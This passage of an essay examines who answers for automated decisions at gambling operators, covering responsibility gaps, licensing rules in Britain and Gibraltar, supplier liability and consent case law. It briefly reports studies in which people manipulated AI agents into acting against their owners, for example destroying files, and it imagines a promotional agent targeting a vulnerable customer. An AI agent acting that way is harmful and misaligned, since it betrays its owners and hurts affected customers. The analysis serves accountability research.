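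Others think the argument relies on too rigid an idea of responsibility. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that the practice of holding people responsible is flexible enough to cope with new technology. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace much of the dispute to an older one about the place of resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes in responsibility. People who think being responsible means being a fair target for resentment will find gaps more easily than people who think it means owing an explanation.

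### When many people contribute

Even if no individual is responsible for a harm, a company may be, because a decision can belong to a company without belonging to any of its members. Suppose three managers are deciding whether to launch a harm-detection model, and agree to launch it only if it misses few enough people and the staff can handle its alerts.

| Manager | Does it miss few enough people? | Can staff handle the alerts? | Should the company launch it? |
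|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote on the two conditions separately, each passes two to one and the company launches the model, although two of the three managers think it shouldn't. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) points out that the literature also uses "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. Such a gap can arise without a learning system. The company could have avoided the result by having the managers vote directly on the launch, so it makes sense to blame the company for a bad procedure.

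A company can change its procedures, return money and lose its licence, even though it has "no soul to blame and no body to kick", a phrase Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote. Champagne and Tonkens suggest another remedy, which they call a "blank check", in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This is fairer if that person could also have refused to use the system, because otherwise the company has merely appointed someone to take the blame.

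By 1980, political theorists were discussing "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Learning systems make this problem worse by adding contributors and making their contributions harder to trace. AI agents may worsen it further. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent could commit a crime for which no one is responsible, because none of its users, developers or deployers has complete control over it. An agent's behaviour may depend on a developer's standing instructions, a user's request, text the model has generated, and messages from other agents.

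An operator's promotional agent could send a bonus to someone who stopped playing because she was in trouble, without anyone intending it. This could happen if the supplier instructs the agent to be persuasive, the marketing team asks it to win back inactive customers, and a second agent supplies a list that includes her. The lack of complete control does little to show that nobody is responsible, because nobody has complete control over a car or a new employee either. The operator could have barred the agent from contacting anyone with recent markers of harm.

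*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes case studies in which people could get agents to act against their owners' interests, for example to destroy files. People around the agents often treated the owner as responsible, but the agents didn't reliably behave as if they were accountable to that owner. These findings could be evidence for a responsibility gap, since the owner's instructions don't guarantee control, but they also make such failures foreseeable. An operator that now gives an agent unrestricted power to issue bonuses, knowing how easily it can go wrong, looks more like Königs's careless engineer than Matthias's lift manufacturer.

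*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers the harder case of an agent that causes harm and has no identifiable owner. This should be rare in licensed gambling, where a named company holds the customer's account and money. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that people will treat agents first as objects, then as minors and only later as responsible individuals. That would challenge the premise that a system can't be responsible. For now, blaming a harm-detection model would achieve nothing, because it has no money to repay anyone with and doesn't understand what it did wrong.

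### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "the responsibility gap" is several problems with different causes. A rule that closes one gap can leave the others open.

| Gap | What is missing | A gambling example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed | A well-tested model misses a customer whose play looked ordinary |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain the decision to the people it affects | An employee can't tell a customer why her account is paused |
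| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies to citizens | A regulator approves a secret scoring method and can't explain it to the public |
| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do it | Managers stop looking for harmed customers because "the system does that" |

A law that made operators pay for every customer whose harm they missed would compensate the victims, but it wouldn't help the employee explain to a customer why their account is paused. It might give managers a reason to look for harm again, but it wouldn't train them to recognise it. Matthias's argument is mainly about culpability. In gambling, the gap in active responsibility may do more damage because it takes effect before anyone is hurt. This gap can arise even with a simple system if people trust it too much.

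Human decisions can also be hard to explain. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that AI systems can make decisions easier to trace by recording the information considered and the options rejected. A compliance employee may not remember in March why she left an account open in January. A system making the same decision could have stored the score it used, if someone had designed it to.

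*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies the division into four to teams of people and robot swarms in emergencies. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the existing concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. A similar distinction is useful in gambling. An investigator who can't find out who raised a threshold lacks knowledge that better records might supply. Better records won't help if the person who must protect customers has no control over the threshold.

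### The case for accepting some gaps

John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), argues that a responsibility gap is sometimes welcome. In a tragic choice, moral considerations conflict and every option wrongs someone. People who make such choices carry a psychological burden, and handing the choice to someone else only passes the burden on. A machine doesn't suffer from having decided, so delegating to it can reduce the burden. But society then has to accept that no one will be responsible in the usual way for some of the results.

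An employee of a gambling site may have to decide whether to cut off a customer who says that the poker table is his only company. Closing his account may harm him, and so may leaving it open. If she makes twenty such decisions a night, there is some case for letting a rule decide and not asking her to defend each outcome.

However, the tragic choice doesn't disappear when the operator automates it. Whoever writes the rule makes that choice for thousands of customers at once, with time to think, so it seems reasonable to ask more of that person than of the employee on the night shift. There is also reason to be suspicious when the company that designs the system would benefit from a responsibility gap. A bookmaker earns money from the customers it fails to stop, and a conflict between revenue and a customer's savings isn't tragic in Danaher's sense.

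### Blaming the nearest person

People seldom leave a serious harm unexplained, and they may blame someone who could have done little to prevent it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the person nearest to it.

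During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers reported that human error was the main cause of the partial meltdown. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and the tank the operators relied on instead stayed full, which misled them. Plant managers had also known for weeks about the clogging problem that started the accident.

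Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. At the steepest angles the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped, so the warning sounded again whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. American headlines concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus had already started to replace the sensors on this model and hadn't yet replaced the ones on that aircraft.

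When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. Investigators later found that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving.

The person nearest to a failure doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that the technicians weren't blamed because they couldn't have known the machine was malfunctioning, and because investigators, after months of work, had already traced the fault to the manufacturer when the story became public. An operator is more likely to become a crumple zone when the news breaks at once and the operator is visible and seems to have had a chance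 to act.

A reviewer who has only one minute for each alert is in a similar position to the pilots. Her name is on every decision, so if she approves a wrong one, the records will show that she did, but they may not show that her managers gave her too little time to check it. Investigators should acknowledge that she made a mistake, as the pilots did, but they should also examine why she had so little time.

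If no employee is involved in a decision, the customer is the person closest to it, and the operator could blame her for ignoring three pop-up messages and never setting a deposit limit. Elish warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. This risk is particularly great in gambling, where many customers are already ashamed of their losses.

### The customer just under the threshold

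Suppose a supplier delivers a model with a recommended alert threshold of 80. The operator's staff receive 600 alerts a day and can't keep up, so a manager raises the threshold to 85, which reduces the alerts to 350 a day. That month a customer's score climbs to 84 and stays there, so the employee on duty sees no alert. In three weeks the customer loses £40,000, all her savings.

The recommended threshold would have flagged her, so the manager's change is one cause of what happened, although a phone call might not have stopped her. The manager's job was to set a safe threshold, and the employee's was to deal with the alerts he received. The table applies the main views on moral responsibility to her case.

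| View | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody could have foreseen that she would score 84, so nobody is responsible for the score. But a person chose 85, so the argument doesn't excuse the threshold. |
| Königs | The manager is to blame if she was careless, for instance if she never checked how many more harmed customers the model would miss. |
| Hindriks and Veluwenkamp | If the new threshold created an unacceptable risk, the people who set or allowed it are indirectly to blame. |
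| Kiener | The manager must answer to the customer even if she was careful, and others who helped to cause the loss may have to as well. |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | The manager may be culpable, and there may still be a gap in explanation if nobody can say why the score was 84. |
| Danaher | A gap can be acceptable when every option wrongs someone, but saving staff time is a poor example of such a choice. |
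| Elish | The operator or the public may blame the employee, who had no control over the threshold. |

These views agree more than the disputes between them suggest. Even Matthias's argument, the most favourable to a responsibility gap, doesn't cover a threshold that a manager set. The supplier's responsibility depends on what it told the operator. If it accurately reported how many people the model misses at each threshold, the manager made an informed choice. If it claimed that the model misses 5% when its own tests found 20%, much of the blame moves to the supplier.

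A real gap in responsibility would require a more careful manager. Suppose she tested the new threshold and found that it missed hardly any more customers, used the time saved to phone high-scoring customers sooner, and had staff check a sample of accounts below 85 every week. The system still missed the customer because her play looked like that of someone much richer. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for this. But a careful human reviewer might have missed her too, so it isn't clear that the system's autonomy is the reason nobody is to blame. Unlike in the cases of the delayed lift and the collapsed bridge, the operator also has the customer's £40,000, and it may owe her some of it back even if everyone behaved well.

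The case above is arrangement B, in which staff see scores and decide what to do. Although a person decides every flagged case, the operator never showed the employee this customer, so the decision to leave her alone was autonomous. He would be partly responsible only if he had another reason to look, such as an angry message from her about a failed deposit, and the time and access to follow it up.

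In arrangement E, the system pauses accounts above the threshold by itself and no employee routinely checks. No one on the night shift can take the blame, which leaves the manager, the operator and the supplier. The manager also loses two excuses she had under B. She can no longer hope that staff will notice a troubled customer in some other way, because she knows they won't. She also can't say she raised the threshold to reduce the workload, which at least made sense when each alert took up an employee's time. An automatic pause needs no reviewer, so a higher threshold does little except reduce complaints from paused customers and bring in more deposits. Moving from B to E therefore makes it harder for her to avoid blame, even though fewer people are involved in the decision.

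## Who must answer: operators, suppliers and named managers

The manager who raised a threshold may deserve blame for the £40,000 a customer lost, but this has no consequences unless someone can make her or her employer account for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is in question, and the forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a regulator, a court or a board of directors. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An operator that publishes a yearly report on its harm-detection model is being open, but it isn't accountable in this sense if nobody can question the report or act on it.

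### An account restriction that nobody decided

Suppose an operator's software suspends a customer's account at two in the morning and withholds £1,800 of her winnings. A fraud model scored her at 91, above the threshold of 90. She has done nothing wrong, but she logged in from a hotel abroad and mistyped her card number twice.

If an employee had suspended the account, a forum could have called on either the employee or the operator to answer for it. Bovens describes four ways to choose who should answer when many people have contributed to an outcome. A forum can hold to account the organisation itself, the person at the top on behalf of everyone below, any member on behalf of the whole group, or each individual for their own actions. Automation mainly affects the last option, because there is no longer an employee who made the decision, but the operator can still answer as a company.

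The forum doesn't change either, but it has to learn about the case. This customer will complain because she can't access her money. A customer whom a harm-detection model has missed probably won't complain, and no employee is there to feel uneasy about her and tell someone.

The law can still require the operator to explain and justify a decision, but this is harder when an automated system makes it. An employee could have said that the foreign login and the failed card payments looked like theft. The operator can say that the score of 91 was above the threshold of 90, which explains the suspension but does not justify it. To justify it, the operator would have to show that 90 is a sensible threshold, given how much fraud it stops and how many innocent customers it locks out. The customer may feel that this defence of a general policy has little to do with her.

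If an employee made the decision, a regulator could ask her whether she had considered that the customer might be on holiday. If a fraud model made it, the regulator can instead have the operator rerun the case with a British login and see whether the score drops below 90. The result may be better evidence than an employee's memory. However, the operator needs the version of the model that was running that night, and if the supplier has since replaced it, there may be no way to find out.

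Judgement is harder with a model because a single mistake proves little. A forum can compare an employee's decision with what a competent colleague would have done, but for a model it has to decide whether the overall rate of mistakes is acceptable, without a settled standard. As for consequences, an operator can retrain or dismiss an employee, whereas a penalty for a model's mistake only helps if it falls on somebody who can change the model or its threshold. A £50,000 fine may not help if the operator saves £500,000 a year by having nobody check suspensions.

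### The licence holder answers

Licensing law holds the operator accountable, whoever built the system. The British Gambling Commission's code of practice makes operators responsible for the actions of third parties they hire for any part of their gambling business. An operator's contract must require the third party to act as if it were bound by the operator's licence conditions. The third party must also supply the information the operator needs for its reports to the regulator, and the operator must be able to end the contract promptly after a breach.

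Gibraltar, a British territory where many online operators are based, plans to apply the same principle expressly to AI. A consultation draft dated 19 November 2026 would revise the Gibraltar Gambling Commissioner's *Remote Technical and Operating Standards* (2012) and add a Standard 15 on AI. Bjoerck (2026), in *Gibraltar draft rules would make operators answer for AI decisions*, quotes its central sentence: "Use of a third-party system does not transfer the licence holder's responsibility." The draft would also require a named accountable person, a way for people to override decisions that affect customers, and disclosure of AI-generated content. If Gibraltar adopts the draft, these requirements will be regulatory standards, whereas the code described in the Malta Gaming Authority's *MGA launches targeted consultation on proposed AI Gaming Charter* is voluntary.

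Requiring that staff have the power to override is a modest demand, because they can have it without ever looking at a case. Requiring a named person may matter more, because it gives the regulator someone to question about the threshold.

The operator remains responsible, but it isn't liable for every wrong decision. Most British duties require operators to have effective processes, so a well-run operator may miss a customer at risk without breaching its licence. The Commission usually penalises operators for poor controls and uses individual customers' losses as evidence of them.

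In March 2023, for example, the Commission announced that three companies in the William Hill group would pay £19.2 million for failures in customer protection and anti-money-laundering checks. One new customer had spent £23,000 within 20 minutes of opening an account, without any checks. The controls for new customers took effect only after someone spending quickly could already have lost a lot of money. The group had also let 331 people gamble on one of its sites even though they had excluded themselves from its sister brand, Mr Green. The Commission said it had seriously considered suspending the group's licence.

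In the same month, the company behind Paddy Power and Betfair had to pay a £490,000 penalty because its automated marketing had sent a promotional notification to the phones of people who had excluded themselves from gambling. The Commission found no evidence that the company had done this on purpose or had let any of them bet, but it still treated the message as a breach. An operator therefore can't escape a penalty by showing that no employee chose to contact self-excluded people.

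### Managers who answer in person

Because a company can treat fines as a cost of doing business, some regulators also make individuals answerable. In Bovens's terms, they hold a person near the top to account for the work of those below her. In Britain, people in certain posts at all but the smallest operators must hold personal management licences. These posts include those in charge of overall strategy, finance, marketing, regulatory compliance and gambling-related IT. The Commission can warn or fine these managers, or suspend or revoke their licences.

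Gibraltar's Gambling Act 2025 introduces personal vetting, which Focus Gaming News' *Gibraltar Gambling Act 2025 enters force* compares to the British licences. Approved people, called regulated individuals, must perform or supervise an operator's regulated functions. A note by the law firm Hassans, *Regulated Functions and Individuals*, lists managing directors, chief operating officers and money-laundering reporting officers among the roles. Existing operators have up to 12 months after the provisions take effect to apply for approval. Caetano (2026) explains in *New Gambling Act* that each approval covers a particular role at a particular operator, so a manager can't automatically take it to another company.

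The British rules make it easier to punish a manager than the Gibraltar bill does. Every British personal licence holder must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the way she does her job doesn't put the operator in breach of its licence. The Gibraltar Gazette's *Gambling Bill 2025* (2025), the text put before the territory's parliament, allows the Commissioner to sanction a manager for the operator's breach only if she broke the rule herself or was "knowingly concerned" in the breach.

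| Question | Britain | Gibraltar, under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs approval? | Managers in specified posts, including compliance and gambling-related IT | Managers in listed posts, and anyone with significant influence over the operator |
| When can the regulator sanction a manager over the operator's breach? | When she failed to take all reasonable steps | When she broke the rule herself or was knowingly concerned in the breach |
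| What if she never checked how many people a new threshold would miss? | She may have failed to take reasonable steps | Her ignorance could protect her from a sanction, but not necessarily from losing her approval |

This difference matters for automated decisions because a manager who leaves everything to the software may truthfully say that she knew nothing. "Knowingly concerned" is a sensible test for a manager who hides money laundering, but another may benefit from it by never asking for an error rate. Under the bill, the Commissioner can still withdraw her approval if she is no longer fit and proper or able to do the job. The bill also lets the government make rules on how regulated individuals must behave, which could impose something like the British duty.

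Neither system guarantees that one manager is in charge of the whole decision. At a British operator, the head of compliance may choose the threshold while the head of IT installs the model's updates and the head of marketing decides how a flag affects a customer's offers. If a flagged customer receives a bonus, each of them can blame a colleague. Gibraltar's bill partly addresses this by requiring an application for approval to include a statement of the person's responsibilities, which the operator must revise when those responsibilities change significantly. A useful statement would record who sets the threshold, who approves updates and who can stop the system.

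The bill also covers people who have no formal senior post. Someone has "significant influence" if she takes important decisions about how the operator carries out its regulated functions, and those decisions risk serious consequences for the operator or for the interests of Gibraltar. A data scientist who sets thresholds might fall under this rule. The loss of a customer's savings would count only indirectly, for instance if it put the operator's licence at risk.

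Draft Standard 15 requires a named person, who would be in a stronger position to act if she were also a regulated individual. The Commissioner can sanction only licence holders and regulated individuals, so if an operator named a junior employee, the regulator could question her but not sanction her. Naming her would also create a moral crumple zone, Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system she couldn't control.

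British finance has had named senior managers for longer, but it is still unclear what they must do about AI. A parliamentary committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, to explain what level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm, according to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*. The FCA has since published examples of good practice, but Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, thinks they do little to clarify what it expects. A gambling regulator that names an accountable person without describing reasonable steps could face the same complaint.

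### What suppliers answer for

Suppliers also have some duties. Under the Gambling Act 2005, a company needs a licence to make, supply, install or adapt gambling software in Britain, and online operators must obtain such software from a licensed supplier. The Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* apply to both operators and suppliers. They concentrate on the games, covering matters such as random number generation and the speed of slots, rather than on how accurately a model detects harm. A supplier of random number generators therefore has much more specific rules to follow than a supplier of risk scores.

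Gibraltar's new law may cover more of the companies that supply risk scores. Suppliers that contract with Gibraltar operators need their own licence, although Hassans notes exceptions for companies in the operator's own group and for services that aren't critical to the gambling. For suppliers of fraud, risk-management or compliance services, Caetano describes a test that depends on whether the supplier controls or processes data that can identify a customer, and on whether the operator has outsourced the function or kept it as part of its own risk management. The annual fee for this type of licence is £50,000.

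A supplier that receives customers' records and sends back scores would probably need a licence under this test. One that sells a model for the operator to run on its own computers might not, even if the two models are identical. The test makes sense for protecting data, but it is less suited to deciding who should answer for a bad score. The law matters for suppliers that do need a licence, because the Commissioner can then fine them or suspend their licences directly.

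Contracts govern most of the relationship between operator and supplier. A supplier may warrant, for example, that its model meets an agreed standard, and may promise to reimburse certain costs if the model falls short. The contract will usually cap what the supplier has to pay. Suppose an operator pays £300,000 a year for a model, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. After a faulty update, the model spends two months missing customers it should have flagged. The operator refunds £900,000 to customers, spends £200,000 on an investigation and receives a £1.5 million fine. The supplier pays £300,000, and the operator bears the other £2.3 million.

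Without the cap, the operator might recover the refunds and the cost of the investigation, but the fine is less certain. In *Safeway v Twigger* (2010), the English Court of Appeal stopped a supermarket chain from recovering a competition-law penalty from its former directors and employees, because the liability was the company's own. A court might treat a commercial contract with a supplier differently. Even if the supplier paid the whole £1.5 million, the breach would stay on the operator's record and its licence would still be at risk.

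### Whether the customer gets her money back

Fines rarely compensate the customers who lost money. William Hill's £19.2 million went to what the Commission calls socially responsible purposes, and penalties under the Gibraltar Gazette bill go into the government's general fund. The Gambling Act 2005 doesn't expressly let customers sue over a breach of licence conditions, so British customers usually have to rely on general negligence or contract law.

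The leading negligence case is *Calvert v William Hill* (2008). Graham Calvert, a greyhound trainer with a gambling disorder, asked William Hill to bar him from telephone betting for six months. Its staff agreed but failed to put the bar in place, and he went on to lose about £2 million. The High Court held that a bookmaker has no general duty to protect problem gamblers from themselves. It found that William Hill owed Calvert a narrower duty, and breached it, because the company had accepted responsibility for carrying out his request. His claim still failed, at trial and on appeal, because the courts found that he would have ruined himself by betting elsewhere.

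The ruling separates two kinds of automated failure. If a customer sets a weekly deposit limit of £100 and a software fault lets her deposit £1,000, her position is similar to Calvert's because the operator undertook to enforce the limit. She would have to show that the operator was careless, for instance by not testing an update. A customer whom a harm-detection model fails to flag has a weaker case, because she made no request and may not have known the model existed. Her case might improve if the operator had advertised that its AI monitors every customer and intervenes when play becomes risky.

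Both customers would then face the argument that they would have lost the money elsewhere. This argument is weaker than it was in 2008 against people who have joined GAMSTOP, which since 2020 has let people exclude themselves from all British-licensed gambling sites at once. It remains a serious obstacle for a customer who never excluded herself, though bank records may help her if they show that she had never used another bookmaker.

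Regulators' codes could gradually change what courts regard as reasonable care. Gibraltar issued its first dedicated safer gambling code for online operators on 2 December 2026. The code expects operators to intervene when customers show signs of harm, not just to offer them self-help tools. Courts may take it into account, according to *Gibraltar's new safer gambling code puts greater responsibility on remote operators* (Goldsmith, 2026). The code could help a customer show that an operator was careless, but it wouldn't prove that the carelessness caused her loss. One Sky Betting customer avoided having to prove negligence by suing over whether he had consented to the company's use of his data.

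Customers have a stronger claim when they can rely on something the system told them. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. British Columbia's small-claims tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was just part of the company's website, and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is easy to apply to a gambling chatbot that wrongly tells a customer her deposit limit is active.

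English courts have taken a similar approach to faulty games. In 2021 the High Court ordered Betfred to pay Andrew Green more than £1.7 million he had won on a blackjack game. Betfred had refused because the game, made by the supplier Playtech, had a defect, but the court found that Betfred's terms didn't clearly exclude such a win. In 2025 the court ruled against Paddy Power, whose game had shown Corrine Durber a jackpot of about £1.1 million. The company had paid her about £20,000 and blamed a programming error for the difference. Neither customer had to show that anyone was careless, only that the operator had promised to pay. A customer who lost money because a model failed to flag her usually has no such promise to enforce.

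She might instead try to sue the supplier. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless, and courts can order them to disclose evidence. But it covers only death or personal injury, damage to property, and loss of data. Its preamble says that purely financial loss doesn't give rise to liability on its own, which appears to rule out a claim for only the money lost on bets.

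A customer could try to get around this through the directive's definition of personal injury, which includes medically recognised damage to mental health. Suppose a faulty recommendation engine sends bonuses to someone who is trying to stop gambling, and her gambling disorder becomes severe. If she can prove this, the directive covers the material losses that result from the injury, such as the cost of treatment and lost wages. She could argue that her later gambling losses also resulted from it. The supplier would reply that she is really suing over the gambling losses and using the injury to bring them in. It is hard to predict which side a court would favour. British customers can't rely on the directive, because the UK left the EU before it was passed.

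The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have required courts, under certain conditions, to presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system to produce a particular output, or to fail to produce one. This would have helped a customer connect an operator's poor testing with a missing alert. She would still have had to prove that the missing alert caused her losses, which Calvert failed to do.

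### Answering for a model the operator can't inspect

The main objection to making operators answer for systems they buy is that they often can't see how those systems work. A supplier may treat its model as a trade secret, as SCHUFA did with its credit scores. It may seem unfair to punish a small bookmaker for a flaw in a product it was never allowed to examine.

Financial firms, which have more resources than most bookmakers, have this problem too. According to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that third parties supplied a third of firms' uses of AI, and that nearly half of the firms using AI said they only partly understood it. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that third-party AI was present in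 53% of the systems that matter most to firms. The two surveys measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how fast this dependence has grown.

However, an operator can test a model without seeing inside it. Suppose it has records of 200 customers who later excluded themselves from gambling. It runs their earlier play through both the current model and the supplier's update, and the current model flags 150 of them while the update flags only 120. The operator can refuse the update without knowing why it is worse. It should also check how many other customers each version flags, because a model could catch all 200 by flagging everyone.

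This works less well for a small operator. If it has only ten such customers, the old version might flag eight and the new one six, a difference that could easily be chance. The operator also can't learn from its own tests that another operator reported the same fault last week. Only the supplier sees results from all its clients, and it may be the only party that knows what data it used to train the model. If twelve operators use the same faulty model, a regulator that pursues them one at a time could fine all twelve before anyone corrects the fault. A similar concern led the British parliamentary committee to recommend that the government designate major providers of AI and cloud services to the financial sector as critical third parties, which would bring them under direct supervision.

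These are good reasons to give suppliers duties as well, such as reporting known faults and publishing error rates at each threshold, but they are weaker reasons to excuse operators. The operator chose the supplier, sets the threshold in most cases, and keeps the money lost by a customer the model misses. If it could avoid responsibility by buying a model it didn't understand, it would have a reason to prefer such models. Customers would also have to pursue a company they had never heard of.

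The regulator can take an operator's limited knowledge into account when it sets the penalty. Gibraltar's bill requires the Commissioner to consider the party's degree of responsibility, its cooperation and what it did to prevent a repeat. An operator that tested a model but received false figures from its supplier would still answer for the breach, but it should pay much less than one that never tested anything.

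An operator that can't get the information it needs can also refuse to buy the model. The Gambling Commission requires British operators to use automated processes for strong indicators of harm, but that duty doesn't require machine learning. A small bookmaker could use a points system that its own staff can check by hand, although it might miss customers whom a more complex model would find.

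## Whether the player's consent shifts responsibility

An operator that is accountable for its software can still argue that the customer is responsible for her own bets and any losses. The argument is that she is an adult, she ticked a box that let the company study her play and send her offers, and nobody forced her to bet.

This argument is partly right. Betting couldn't exist if losers could always claim their stakes back, and a customer who enjoys spending £500 a month on it and can afford to has good reason to resent a company that overrides her. In 2024 the High Court rejected Lee Gibson's claim against Betfair for losses of up to £1.4 million. The judge wrote that a losing gambler should not be able to "escape the consequences of his decisions", as the law firm Woods Whur reports in *Landmark High Court case rules against gambler seeking repayment of losses* (2024).

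Consent covers only what a person has agreed to. A patient who consents to surgery accepts the risk of a scar, but not the risk that the surgeon will be drunk. A customer who bets £20 at known odds accepts that she may lose it. It is harder to say what she accepts when she lets an operator profile her, because the profile affects which offers she sees and when, and so influences the later choices she is supposed to be responsible for.

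### Responsible gambling and safer gambling

The argument from consent is closely related to an approach called responsible gambling. That approach's best-known statement is the Reno model, which the psychologists Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer published in 2004. In their view, the final decision to gamble belongs to the individual, who needs accurate information to make it well. They also argue that the industry, governments and health services should work together to inform people and reduce harm.

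Wang, Bush-Evans and colleagues note in *An Integrative Review of Transparency for Safer Gambling* that people often use "responsible gambling" and "safer gambling" interchangeably, but that responsible gambling usually stresses the customer's self-control, while safer gambling requires operators to actively protect customers. Suppose a customer's deposits have tripled and she has dismissed three pop-up messages about deposit limits. An operator following the responsible gambling approach might conclude that it offered help and she declined. Under the safer gambling approach, the operator should treat her dismissals as further evidence that something is wrong, and phone her or impose a limit.

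The Reno model suits a customer who doesn't know enough about the game, because the operator can tell her the odds. But profiling creates a different kind of ignorance, which knowing the odds won't fix. For example, the operator may know that she deposits most on Friday nights after a loss, a pattern she has never noticed herself.

### Two emails a day

The British courts have examined the argument from consent most closely in a case against Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG). The claimant, anonymised as RTM, describes himself as a "recovering online gambling addict", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). A lawyer at the firm representing SBG told the podcast iGaming Daily that RTM had bet with the company since 2010, but legal time limits restricted his claim to the period from 2017 to about the start of 2019.

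In April 2017 RTM activated an account and clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner. At first he received no direct marketing. SBG's records show that his marketing preference changed on 26 July, and the marketing began two days later. RTM couldn't remember opting in, and SBG couldn't show exactly what he had clicked.

In spring 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, SBG asked its customers to consent again. Its records show that RTM ticked four boxes to confirm he had read and accepted the new terms and the privacy notice, and then chose to continue with his current marketing preferences. RTM did not remember this. He said he hadn't read the notice, and that if he ticked the boxes it was to make them go away.

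SBG built a profile of RTM, mostly from his betting transactions. By his account, it sent him two marketing emails a day on average. Direct Message News' *Judge rules sky bets marketing unlawful* (2026) puts the total at around 1,389 over 2017 and 2018. It also reports that SBG labelled him a high-value customer and, when he stopped logging in, marked him as someone to win back. RTM argued that the marketing led him to gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have.

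### The High Court's view of consent

On 23 January 2025 Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in RTM's favour. She considered what he had understood and wanted, whether any inattention was freely chosen, and what evidence SBG had of his consent. The second question matters because hardly anyone reads privacy notices. A customer who ignores a clear notice because she would rather do something else has chosen not to know what it says, and in the judge's view she can legally be held to that choice.

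RTM's inattention was different, because he experienced the consent boxes as an obstacle to gambling. The judge found that he had not given the matter any real thought, that his gambling problem had impaired his autonomy "to a real degree", and that he had not consented freely enough. She accepted that the 2018 process would normally be good evidence of consent. But no process can guarantee that every customer chooses freely, and she placed the risk that some do not on the company. She called the decision finely balanced and confined it to RTM's circumstances and the period in question.

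After the ruling, campaigners urged regulators to investigate operators' advertising algorithms, according to SBC News' *Advertising consent a blind spot for UK Gambling* (2025). RTM was still seeking compensation for financial losses and distress, according to Brick Court Chambers' *High Court rules against Sky Betting & Gaming in data protection claim* (2025). But barristers at 5 Essex Chambers warned in *Consent, gambling addiction, and the importance of the individual facts* (2025) that he might not recover substantial losses because of the difficulty of proving causation, which had already defeated Graham Calvert's claim against William Hill.

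### The Court of Appeal's reversal

SBG won its appeal on all five grounds on 21 April 2026. The Court of Appeal held in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026) that the test for consent is objective. A company must prove that the customer did something to signal agreement, such as ticking a box, and that this signal was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A court decides these points from what the two sides communicated and the general relationship between them, without asking what was in the customer's mind or whether he was addicted.

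Lord Justice Warby, who wrote the judgment, relied partly on the wording of the GDPR, which defines consent as an "indication" of a person's wishes, and an indication is an outward act. He also thought the High Court's test unworkable, because any customer might have a hidden addiction or even be acting under blackmail, and no company could design a consent process that ruled this out. Sellers of alcohol would face the same problem. And he could not tell how impaired a person's autonomy had to be before their consent stopped counting. The law generally holds adults with mental capacity to their decisions, including unwise and irrational ones.

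SBG and the data protection regulator, the ICO, which had joined the case to assist the court, both proposed a compromise in which a customer's addiction would be relevant to consent if the company knew or ought to have known about it. The judges rejected this too, so SBG had conceded more than the court required. They reasoned that a court would have to investigate both the customer's condition and the company's knowledge. Because the company has to prove consent, it might also have to prove that the customer was not impaired, or that it could not have known he was.

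The concern about certainty is persuasive when a company cannot know about an addiction, but less so in gambling, where operators must look for signs of harm anyway and may have a risk score on file. Lord Justice Warby answered that other parts of data protection law could probably deal with such cases.

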